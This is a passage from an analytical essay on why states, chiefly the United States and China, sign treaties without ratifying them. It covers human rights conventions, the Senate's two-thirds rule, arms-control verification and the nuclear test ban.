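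Moravcsik tested this on the 1949–50 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights. New democracies pressed for binding enforcement, while established democracies sided with dictatorships against it. In a working paper, Simmons doubted that the finding extends far beyond Europe in that period.

On this account, an American president might leave a rights treaty unratified even with a friendly Senate, because the United States would get little from it. Moravcsik's theory also predicts that autocracies will resist enforceable rights commitments. China has ratified six rights treaties but has generally refused the court and inquiry procedures that would make its commitments enforceable, so its ratifications don't clearly contradict the theory.

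### Promising what a state already does

States comply with most of their treaties, but that may be because they choose easy ones. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compared such states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to simpler music. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

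Deeper treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need heavier penalties. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can sustain only about 37 percent. The paper found little depth in much of Cold War arms control. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, would have let each side increase its multiple-warhead land-based missiles by 40 percent by 1985.

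This creates a selection effect, in which a ratified treaty may get credit for conduct that led the state to ratify. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) raised that problem in research on treaty compliance. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that selection bias is real but argued that a treaty can both sort states and constrain them. Reservations make the sorting harder to see because a state can use them to make a deep treaty shallow for itself, much as the United States did with the ICCPR.

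### An illustrative model of a rights treaty

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It is much simpler than published work such as *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009), which also treats ratifying and complying as linked choices. It has two rules:

- Sign if P > S, where P is the praise for signing and S is the cost of signing.
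- Ratify if G > D + q × C, where G is the added gain from ratifying, D is the political cost at home, C is the cost of complying and q is the chance that someone holds the state to its promise.

Let P be 3 and S be 1, so every government signs. Let G be 2, since most of the praise has already arrived.

| Government | D | C | q | D + q × C | Ratifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy with a difficult legislature and strong courts | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 7 | No |
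| The same democracy, using reservations | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Autocracy that controls its courts | 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Democracy that already complies and needs a simple majority | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

The autocracy would have to change the most but still ratifies, because it doesn't expect anyone to make it comply. If the treaty threatened one-party rule and C rose to 40, the autocracy's total would be 2.5 and it would sign without ratifying. This may explain China's position on the ICCPR. A new democracy that valued binding its successors might put G at 8, enough to ratify even on the terms in the first row.

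The model is weakest on the US Senate. It assumes that a president can overcome domestic opposition by accepting the political damage, but a minority of senators can block a treaty however much the president wants it.

### Adding a rival's restraint

With an arms treaty, a state also gains from its rival's restraint, which a rights treaty can't offer. Call the value of that restraint R and the chance that the rival's cheating goes undetected u. The second rule becomes:

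- Ratify if G + (1 − u) × R > D + q × C.

For the democracy in the first row, G is still 2, D is 4 and C is 10, but q is 1 because a rival that catches a violation can respond by building weapons of its own. The gain from ratifying must now exceed 14, twice the threshold for the rights treaty. If R is 20 and half of all cheating would go undetected (u = 0.5), the gain is only 12 and the state stops at signature. If a quarter would go undetected, the gain is 17 and the state ratifies. With these values, it ratifies only when u is below 0.4.

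If R were 12 or less, even perfect detection would not be enough for the state to ratify. The state may ratify a shallower treaty even with weaker monitoring. With R at 3, C at 1 and D at 2, it ratifies as long as u is below two-thirds, but it gains much less by doing so.

Leaders have more reason to ratify an arms treaty than a rights treaty, because a signature alone usually can't secure the rival's restraint. Some senators who would oppose a rights treaty may also want limits on a rival's weapons, which would lower D.

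### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors can reduce u, but rivals often can't agree on enough inspection to make a limit work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. A deal must be transparent enough to make cheating too risky, but secure enough that the inspecting state doesn't gain a decisive military advantage from what it learns. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns where the base's defenses are weak. If the inspecting state would then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, the other state has good reason to keep the inspectors out.

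In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, two states can make a "closed deal" without inspections if what each can detect on its own, through satellites or spies, is enough to deter cheating. Otherwise they need an "open deal", which works only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without exposing too many secrets. If inspections posed no risk to secrets, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

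The illustrative model can include this risk as a further cost, E, on the right-hand side. Suppose inspections cut u from 0.5 to 0.1. The gain then rises from 12 to 20, against a cost of 14 plus E, so the state ratifies only if the exposed secrets are worth less than 6.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Their interwar case is less clear. They argue that the great powers could limit large warships because spies could reliably verify compliance, but Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

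How severe the problem is depends on the treaty's limit and on the state. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a cap of one hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when the rival has none. Inspections are also less dangerous for an open society where civilian firms own the relevant sites than for a secretive one where the army runs them.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* reasonably objects that a deal's enforcement matters only if rivals want the deal. In the model, a state that expects to win an arms race might value its rival's restraint so little that no inspection scheme would persuade it to accept a deal.

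Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish the two uses, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look harder. If the technology is everywhere, they see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe applied the two questions to 24 military technologies:

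| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for AI, noting that states sharing complex safety technology risk exposing sensitive information.

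### What would count for or against each theory

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap approval | Governments join poorly monitored treaties whatever they intend to do | Joining brings no reward, or governments that join for praise later change their conduct |
| Opposition at home | Ratification is slower where more people can block it, and leaders look for forms that avoid the vote | Leaders leave treaties unratified when they have the votes |
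| Binding successors | New democracies accept outside enforcement; established democracies and autocracies avoid it | Established democracies lead the push for compulsory courts |
| Shallow promises | States ratify what they already do, and deeper treaties carry stronger penalties | A treaty with weak enforcement produces a large change in conduct |
| Inspection and secrecy | Rivals limit weapons that they can monitor from afar or inspect without exposing much else | Rivals accept inspections that reveal major secrets, or reject a valuable limit that they could verify safely |
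| Dual-use technology | Limits rarely emerge on widely used technology whose military uses are hard to distinguish | A durable, verified limit on such a technology |

Several of these explanations predict that the United States will leave rights treaties unratified, so counting unratified treaties can't show which is right. How presidents act is better evidence. If they submit treaties to the Senate, campaign for them and lose, opposition at home is the better explanation. If they sign and make little effort afterward, they may have wanted only the approval that comes with signing, or seen little benefit in being bound.

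## Case histories of rights treaties left unratified

President Clinton's administration signed the child rights convention but never sent it to the Senate. President Carter sent the women's convention to the Senate eight days after losing re-election. President Obama's administration got the disability convention to a floor vote, where it fell five votes short of the required two-thirds. China's leaders face no comparable vote on the ICCPR, but they haven't ratified it either.

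### The Bricker Amendment

American opposition to rights treaties took its modern form in the early 1950s, when Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, tried to amend the Constitution to limit the effect of treaties on domestic law. One of his targets was *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 Supreme Court ruling about migratory birds. Lower courts had considered hunting a matter for the states and struck down a federal law protecting the birds. The federal government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Court upheld that law, so a treaty could apparently give Congress a power it otherwise lacked.

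Few people worried about treaties' effect on state law until the UN began writing rights treaties. President Truman sent the Genocide Convention to the Senate in 1949. In 1950 a California appeals court relied on the UN Charter to strike down a state law that kept Japanese immigrants from owning land. The state's supreme court later rejected that reasoning and struck down the law under the US Constitution instead. Leaders of the American Bar Association warned that treaties could override state law, and some southern senators feared that the federal government would use them against racial segregation.

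Bricker's main proposal would have let a treaty become domestic law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. President Eisenhower opposed it as a limit on his conduct of foreign policy. As a concession to its supporters, however, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told a Senate committee in April 1953 that the administration would not join the human rights covenants then being drafted. The Senate rejected Bricker's version in February 1954. A milder substitute then received 60 votes to 31, one short of the two-thirds that a constitutional amendment needs.

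The Senate has since obtained much of what Bricker wanted by attaching conditions to individual treaties, as the legal scholar Louis Henkin argued in 1995. The non-self-executing declaration on the ICCPR is an example. *Missouri v. Holland* is still good law, and opponents of the disability convention cited it sixty years after Bricker's amendment failed.

### The child rights convention

Poland proposed a convention on children's rights in 1978, and a UN working group spent the next decade drafting it. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* describes the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations as leading participants, but neither signed the finished text because of concerns about sovereignty, parental rights and the effect on state and federal law. The House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, urged ratification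 in September 1990.

Madeleine Albright, Clinton's ambassador to the UN, signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in February 1995. The administration said it would send the treaty to the Senate with conditions protecting the powers of the states and existing criminal penalties, probably including the juvenile death penalty, but it never did. Republicans had taken control of the Senate a month before the signing, and Jesse Helms, a firm opponent of the treaty, now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, which handles treaties. George W. Bush's administration opposed the convention outright. Obama's began a review in 2009 and still described the treaty as under review in early 2015. No later president has sent it to the Senate.

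Many objections concern parents' authority. Critics fear that Article 16, on a child's privacy, would stop parents from searching a child's room, that Article 19, on violence, would outlaw spanking, and that the articles on education would let officials interfere with home schooling. Supporters answer that the convention mainly restrains governments, that Article 5 requires respect for parents' rights and duties, and that its committee of 18 experts can only make recommendations. Supporters are right about enforcement, but in 2006 the committee interpreted the convention as requiring a ban on all corporal punishment, including at home, so critics are right about its position on spanking.

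The objection about states' powers has a firmer legal basis. State law governs most of American education, juvenile justice, custody and adoption. The convention forbids life sentences without parole for juvenile offenders, but Human Rights Watch (2009) counted 39 states that allowed them and more than 2,500 people serving them. If the United States had ratified without a reservation, the federal government would have had to override those states or break the treaty. Supporters note that Canada and Australia, which are also federations, ratified the convention.

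Opponents in Congress have also tried, as Bricker did, to limit treaties by constitutional amendment. In the 2013–14 Congress, Representative Mark Meadows proposed an amendment to make parents' liberty to raise and educate their children a fundamental right that no treaty could override.

### The two protocols that the United States ratified

In 2000 the UN adopted two optional protocols to the child rights convention, one on child soldiers and one on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. They are legally separate treaties, so a country can join them without joining the convention. Clinton signed both in July 2000, the Senate consented in June 2002, and the United States ratified them that December.

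According to the Congressional Research Service, the two protocols passed more easily because American law was widely thought to meet most of their standards already. The protocol on child soldiers bars governments from conscripting anyone under 18, but it lets them accept younger volunteers and requires only "feasible" steps to keep those volunteers out of direct combat. The United States could therefore keep enlisting 17-year-olds with their parents' consent. But 17-year-old Americans had served in the 1991 Gulf War, so the armed services had to adopt rules to keep them out of the fighting. The other protocol covers conduct that federal and state law already punished, and it has little domestic opposition.

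The Senate also stated that joining the protocols created no obligations under the convention. But both protocols require reports to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, which opponents of the convention regard as a threat to American families. Senators evidently could accept the committee's scrutiny when it concerned child soldiers or trafficking rather than ordinary family life.

### The women's convention

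Carter signed the women's convention in July 1980 and submitted it to the Senate on November 12, with ten weeks left in office. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* (2002) reports that the committee held hearings in 1988 and 1990 but took no vote, because neither the Reagan nor the first Bush administration supported ratification.

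CEDAW's best chance of ratification came under Clinton. In 1993, according to Human Rights Watch (2002), 68 senators signed a letter asking the president to support ratification, one more than two-thirds of the full Senate. The committee approved the treaty by 13 votes to 5 in September 1994, in the last days of the session. *CEDAW in the US* recounts that several senators then placed holds on it. A hold is a senator's notice of objection to bringing a matter to the floor. Overcoming a hold takes time, and the Senate had almost none left. Republicans won the Senate that November. The treaty went back to the committee, which under Helms took no action on it for the next six years.

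Joseph Biden chaired the Senate committee in 2002, when the State Department placed the convention among treaties that were "generally desirable and should be approved". A few months later the Justice Department began a review, and the administration asked Biden to wait. Officials objected to recommendations from the convention's UN monitoring committee, which had criticized Belarus for reintroducing Mother's Day and urged China to decriminalize prostitution. Secretary of State Colin Powell added that 18 other treaties were more urgent. Biden went ahead, and on July 30 the Senate committee approved the convention by 12 votes to 7. Two Republicans and all ten Democrats voted for it.

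The committee's resolution would have removed most of the treaty's practical demands on the United States. Under its four reservations, the United States would have accepted no new duty to regulate private conduct, assign women to all combat units, require equal pay for different jobs of comparable value, or provide paid maternity leave. Even so, the full Senate did not vote on it in 2002 and has not done so since, including during Biden's presidency.

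Campaigners turned to city councils largely because they had failed in Washington. In 1998 San Francisco passed an ordinance that adopted the convention's principles and required city departments to examine how their budgets, services and hiring affected women. By 2019 nine cities had passed such ordinances, and another 32 cities and counties had passed resolutions of support. Unlike the American signature, a city ordinance is enforceable in domestic law, but only within that city and only until the council repeals it. San Francisco could have passed the same ordinance even if Carter had never signed the treaty.

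### The disability convention

George W. Bush's administration took part in negotiating the disability convention but announced early on that it did not intend to join, because it considered disability a matter for domestic law. Obama signed the treaty in July 2009 and sent it to the Senate in May 2012. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 13 to 6 that July.

The full Senate voted 61 to 38 for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities on December 4, 2012, five votes short of the required two-thirds. The one absent senator, Mark Kirk of Illinois, supported the treaty but was recovering from a stroke. His vote would not have reduced the shortfall, because with 100 senators voting the threshold would have risen from 66 to 67. PolitiFact's *38 Republicans vote against ratification* counts eight Republicans in favor. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations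 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* gives only six, but this must be an error. The Democrats and their allies held just 53 seats, so at least eight of the 61 votes in favor came from Republicans.

The treaty drew heavily on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader disabled in the Second World War, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. Its supporters promised that it would not change American law, and the committee wrote that promise into the resolution. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, cited this as an important reason for voting yes.

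But the promise also weakened the case for ratifying. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012), Mike Lee of Utah asked John Kerry why the Senate should make the treaty part of American law if it did nothing. Kerry replied that it would let the United States press other countries to raise their standards, which would help disabled American veterans who traveled abroad. The benefits were therefore indirect and mostly overseas, while the Home School Legal Defense Association and its allies warned parents of a threat at home. They argued that Article 7, which makes a disabled child's best interests a primary consideration, would let officials overrule parents. Chris Coons of Delaware said that dozens of people had contacted his office to demand a no vote, although the treaty would not change home schooling.

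James Inhofe of Oklahoma worried that UN officials could alter the treaty later. Kerry answered that no amendment could affect the United States without the Senate's consent, which was nearly right. The exception is amendments about how the monitoring committee works, which can bind every party once two-thirds have accepted them, but only if the parties first agree by consensus to adopt them.

Opponents also objected to the timing. The vote took place after the November election but before the new Congress met, and 36 senators had signed a letter opposing any treaty vote in that period. With 99 senators voting, 34 could block the treaty, so the signers had enough votes to defeat it by themselves. Supporters pointed out that the Senate had approved treaties in post-election sessions 19 times since the 1970s.

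The committee tried again in July 2014 and added an understanding that nothing in the convention limits home schooling. It approved the treaty 12 to 6, but the full Senate did not take it up. If home schooling had been the main obstacle, that change should have won over more Republicans.

By then the opponents had a more careful legal argument, which four Republicans set out in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2014). The proposed federalism reservation used nearly the same wording as the ICCPR understanding on state and local governments. The four senators could not tell whether the reservation reduced what the United States was promising or only decided which level of government would carry it out. If it did not reduce the promise, the country might be in breach from the start, because the administration had conceded in its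 own analysis that some states' guardianship laws fell short. They also argued that, under *Missouri v. Holland*, Congress might use the treaty to legislate in areas that belonged to the states.

The Supreme Court had just passed up a chance to settle whether a treaty can expand federal power. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, had spread chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, and federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 2014 the Court threw out her conviction by reading that law narrowly, and it left *Missouri v. Holland* in place. The four senators' worry therefore had some basis. But Curtis Bradley, a law professor whose testimony they relied on, had recommended addressing it without rejecting the treaty, by adding a reservation that the treaty would not expand federal power. The committee's resolution did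 not include such a reservation.

### China and the covenant on civil and political rights

After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Western governments proposed a resolution criticizing China almost every year at the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva. China worked hard to defeat these resolutions, and signing treaties helped. It signed the economic rights covenant in October 1997, two days before President Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Washington. In March 1998 Beijing announced that it would sign the ICCPR, and within days the Clinton administration said it would not sponsor a resolution that year. The European Union had already decided against one. Clinton visited China in June, and China signed the ICCPR on October 5.

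That December, less than three months after the signing, Chinese courts sentenced three founders of the China Democracy Party to between 11 and 13 years in prison. The party had tried to register as a legal opposition party, and the covenant protects freedom of association. China had received much of the diplomatic benefit before it signed, so its case fits better than any of the American cases with the theory that states sign to win easy approval.

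Chinese officials have not rejected ratification. They usually say that China must first bring its laws into line with the covenant. President Hu Jintao said in Paris in January 2004 that the government would submit the covenant to the National People's Congress once conditions were ripe, and Premier Wen Jiabao said in 2008 that ministries were working to ratify it as soon as possible.

Some of the promised reforms did follow. In 2013 China abolished "re-education through labor", under which police could detain people for up to four years without trial. It also cut the number of capital crimes from 68 to 46 in two steps, in 2011 and 2015. But other changes went the opposite way. A 2012 law let police hold suspects in national security cases for up to six months outside ordinary detention centers, and a 2018 law let anti-corruption investigators detain people for months without a lawyer. In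 a confidential 2013 circular, the Party also told officials to resist constitutional democracy, judicial independence and "universal values".

The official explanation is therefore only partly convincing. Chinese law did conflict with the ICCPR, but China had ratified the economic rights covenant in 2001 despite a conflict over trade unions, by stating that its own labor laws took priority. Such a statement would be harder to write for the ICCPR, which requires genuine elections and independent courts. More than a hundred Chinese scholars, lawyers and journalists publicly urged ratification in February 2013. As of December 2026, the Standing Committee had not ratified the ICCPR, and the government had set no date for ratification.

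### Federalism, sovereignty, party and the two-thirds rule

China's 28-year delay shows that a treaty can stall even in a country without a Senate. In the United States, though, the two-thirds rule blocked the disability convention in 2012, when it received 61 votes, enough to pass almost any ordinary bill. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since January 1967, so every treaty needs votes from both.

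The rule also matters before any vote takes place. A president who expects to lose has little reason to submit a treaty, which is probably why the child rights convention never reached the Senate. Expected defeat is a weaker explanation for why the women's convention stalled in 1994, since 68 senators had already signed a letter calling for presidential support. Some of them might still have voted no, because signing a letter is easier than voting for a treaty, but the holds and the calendar prevented a vote.

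In July 2002 the Justice Department used the women's convention to argue that party had not prevented ratification. Daniel Bryant, an assistant attorney general, listed the combinations of Democratic and Republican presidents and Senates since 1980 and noted that none had produced a vote. But for 12 of those 22 years the president did not support ratification, so the Senate's inaction in that period is weak evidence of how it would have voted. Both committee approvals of the women's convention came under Democratic chairmen. In 2012 every Democrat who voted supported the disability convention, while 38 of 46 Republicans opposed it.

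Party alone doesn't explain the record either. The Senate approved the torture convention and the ICCPR under a Republican president, in 1990 and 1992. Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate in 2009–10 and 2021–22 without holding a floor vote on the women's convention. The delay in sending the disability convention to the Senate may also have contributed to its defeat. The Democrats and their allies held 60 seats when Obama signed it but only 53 when the Senate voted, and it fell five votes short.

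Senators objected to all three conventions on grounds of sovereignty, but they applied the objection inconsistently. The Senate accepted the ICCPR, the torture convention and the two child protocols, although all four involve review by UN experts. Federalism is a more specific concern, and a real one for the child rights convention, but the Senate dealt with it for the ICCPR by attaching an understanding.

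The main difference between the treaties that failed and those that passed is that the failed ones deal more closely with family life, schooling and relations between the sexes. Organized groups of parents and religious conservatives, whose influence was mostly in the Republican Party, objected to them. Because ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, a minority of senators could act on these objections and block it. Opponents based their legal arguments on sovereignty and federalism. This account fits the American cases better than any of the four explanations alone, though it rests on only a few treaties.

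### Whether to promise what a state will not enforce

Some opponents defend non-ratification as more honest. In 2002 Helms and two colleagues called the women's convention a "fig leaf" for governments such as North Korea's. They pointed out that Afghanistan had signed it in 1980 and that American soldiers, not a treaty, had removed the Taliban. In 1994 a group of Republican senators had argued that unenforceable standards dilute human rights law. The four senators who opposed the disability convention in 2014 argued that a country that ratifies a treaty and then fails to meet its standards damages its standing with its allies and its influence over other countries.

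Jeff Flake of Arizona made a narrower argument in the same report. He accepted that strong conditions could resolve the concerns about sovereignty, but doubted that ratification would change anything in other countries, since the treaty could not compel them to act. The Heritage Foundation's *Ratifying the Disabilities Convention Will Not Help Americans with Disabilities* makes a similar case, stressing the Obama administration's concession that the treaty would give disabled people in the United States no new protection.

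Opponents of the disability convention sometimes argued both that it would do nothing and that it would endanger American families. These claims conflict if taken literally, but a senator could reasonably vote no because the benefits seemed small and the legal effects uncertain.

Human Rights Watch holds that a country can ratify a rights treaty before all its laws comply, and that the monitoring committee's reviews then help identify what needs to change. After the 2012 vote, it called the result a missed opportunity for global leadership on disability rights (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

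In 2002, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee majority argued that American diplomats could more easily hold other governments to the women's convention if the United States were a party to it. Sima Samar, Afghanistan's former minister for women's affairs, wrote to the Senate that American ratification would help Afghan women cite the treaty in debates over their own laws. Her argument is stronger than the general appeal to leadership because she identified who would use the treaty and how.

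The majority also cited the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc promised to respect human rights. Dissidents then quoted the act against their own governments, which counts against Helms's view that insincere promises are useless. But the example does little to show that the United States needed to ratify the women's convention, because the act was a political commitment that no state had to ratify.

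## Case histories of the nuclear test ban and the Rome Statute

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, and has ratified neither. It has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but it withdrew its signature from the Rome Statute in 2002 and imposed sanctions on the court itself in October 2026.

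### A treaty that needs 44 particular states

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, under water and in space, so the new ban mainly affected underground testing. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 in a forum that decides by consensus, which allowed India to block the final text in August 1996. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history from a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

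The 44 states that must ratify are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list to include India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing permanently while those three remained free to test. India saw the rule as an attempt to pressure it into joining. It also objected that the treaty did not promise disarmament and let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons by other means, such as computer simulation.

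The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026, but the treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44 states required for it to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The article also lists Indonesia as not having ratified, but Indonesia did so in 2012.

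The rule gives each state that has not ratified a reason to wait for the others. If China ratified, the treaty would still not bind the United States or India, and China would have lost some bargaining power. Negotiators wanted to prevent any important state from testing while the rest stopped, but the rule they chose lets any state on the list keep the treaty from taking effect.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

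President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. Helms, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defense and climate change. In September 1999, after Democrats threatened to hold up other business, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within two weeks. Democrats accepted, then found they were far short of the two-thirds they needed. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few opponents refused to change the schedule. On October 13 the Senate voted 48 to 51, with only four Republicans in favor, so the treaty did not win even a simple majority.

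Opponents argued that other countries could cheat. A state might set off a small device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock wave, and learn something about weapon design while the United States obeyed the ban. Supporters answered that the treaty would add monitoring stations and inspections to existing American intelligence, and that explosions small enough to hide would be of little use to a country with no testing experience. The second argument was less convincing for Russia and China, which had already tested many weapons.

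The other dispute was over whether America could keep its own weapons reliable without testing them. The materials in a warhead change with age, and scientists had sometimes settled doubts about a design by exploding one. From the mid-1990s the Energy Department relied instead on "stockpile stewardship", which combines inspections of dismantled warheads, supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the arsenal was safe and reliable, but that they could not yet promise these methods would always be an adequate substitute for testing. Clinton had pledged to leave the treaty if a serious problem arose that only a test could solve. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests are at stake, but skeptics doubted any president would do so.

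The reliability argument has weakened since 1999. The laboratories have assessed the arsenal every year without calling for a return to testing, and a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2012 that the United States could maintain it without tests as long as the government paid for the work. But the treaty's prospects have not improved. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but after Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010 he concentrated on New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. President Biden supported the CTBT but did not ask for a vote. Opposition at home explains this record well. President Clinton submitted the test ban to the Senate, which no president has done with the child rights convention, and he campaigned for it but lost the vote.

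### China's wait and Russia's reversal

China signed the CTBT on the same day as the United States. In 2000 its government announced that it had sent the treaty to the National People's Congress, where it remains. China's leaders have chosen to delay, and many outside analysts think they are waiting for the United States to ratify first. That would be reasonable under the 44-state rule, and it also lets China keep the option of testing again, which may be more useful to China than to the United States. China has carried out 45 declared tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China has far less data for simulations, and its nuclear arsenal is growing.

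Russia ratified the test ban treaty in June 2000, eight months after the US Senate rejected it. In October 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin proposed revoking Russia's ratification to match the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The Duma approved the bill by 412 votes to none, and Putin signed it that November. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did.

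Russia's withdrawal of its ratification changed little legally, because the test ban treaty had never taken effect. Russia meant to signal that it would no longer accept a stricter commitment than the United States. The withdrawal also showed how easily a leader can undo a ratification when the legislature is compliant.

### The American testing order of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Energy Department is responsible for such tests, and its secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions. Within days, Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. By late September 2026, neither country had conducted a test. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said that month that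 the administration had taken no active steps toward testing in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

The administration justified the order by accusing Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In 2026 the administration alleged that China had set off a very small explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. According to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the text of another speech by Kimball, the international monitoring data from that day are inconclusive. The recorded event could have been a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

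The treaty provides for on-site inspections in cases like this. A party could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, and it would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the executive council approved. But no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires the missing ratifications. No one can therefore settle the suspicion, and it has become an argument for testing. An inspection might not have settled it either, since a very small explosion in a deep tunnel may leave little evidence, but refusing an authorized inspection would have been a clear violation.

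### Why nearly every country has stopped testing

Nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 test explosions in the half century before the CTBT. Since it opened for signature, the only countries to test openly have been India and Pakistan, both in May 1998, and North Korea, which has tested six times, most recently in September 2017.

National moratoria preceded the test ban treaty. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. Congress made the American pause law that autumn and prohibited tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Under the law's terms, that prohibition lapsed when India tested in 1998, but the United States continued to refrain from testing as a matter of policy.

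Simulation then made the moratoria easier to keep. American scientists compare computer models with the results of past tests and with laboratory experiments, including "subcritical" ones, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all accept that the CTBT permits such experiments. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the test ban was therefore fairly shallow for the United States, which could maintain its arsenal without test explosions, and deeper for a country that still needed to test new designs.

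The monitoring system helps each government trust that its rivals have also stopped testing. Sensors around the world detect shock waves in the ground and oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a center in Vienna, which shares the results with every signatory. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are in place. The network was little more than half built when North Korea held its first test in 2006, but it detected the explosion, which was smaller than one kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). The signatories pay for the system even though the treaty has not taken effect. This funding is vulnerable to budget disputes, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

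Governments also fear that if they test, their rivals will too. An American test would give Russia and China a reason to hold their own, and China could learn more from testing than the United States would. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that a return to testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

### How much of this the treaty caused

Three of the five main nuclear powers stopped testing before negotiations on the CTBT began, so the finished treaty cannot explain why they stopped. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation. But the 1992 American law required the president to plan for a worldwide ban by 1996, which suggests that the hope of a treaty had some influence on Congress.

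The treaty's effect is easier to see in France and China. Both announced during the negotiations that they needed a last round of tests before they could stop. France planned eight, carried out six and stopped in January 1996. China tested on July 29, 1996, and announced a moratorium starting the next day, eight weeks before it signed the treaty. China had no obvious technical reason to stop testing then, so the treaty probably determined the date.

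Every country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since September 1996 had refused to sign the test ban. Much of this pattern is a selection effect rather than evidence that signature alone restrains states. India stayed out partly to keep the option of testing, and it tested within two years. Most of the 188 signatories have never had a weapon to test. India and Pakistan have also refrained from testing since 1998, though neither has signed the treaty. Sanctions discouraged both, and India also had an interest in civilian nuclear trade that a new test would endanger.

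The treaty has probably done more to prolong the halt in nuclear testing than to start it. The United States and Russia might well have stopped testing in the 1990s without it, though it is more doubtful that China would have. But without the treaty, governments would have had no agreed ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions and almost certainly no shared global monitoring network. The ban and the network make it harder for a government to resume testing quietly or to claim that a test is normal.

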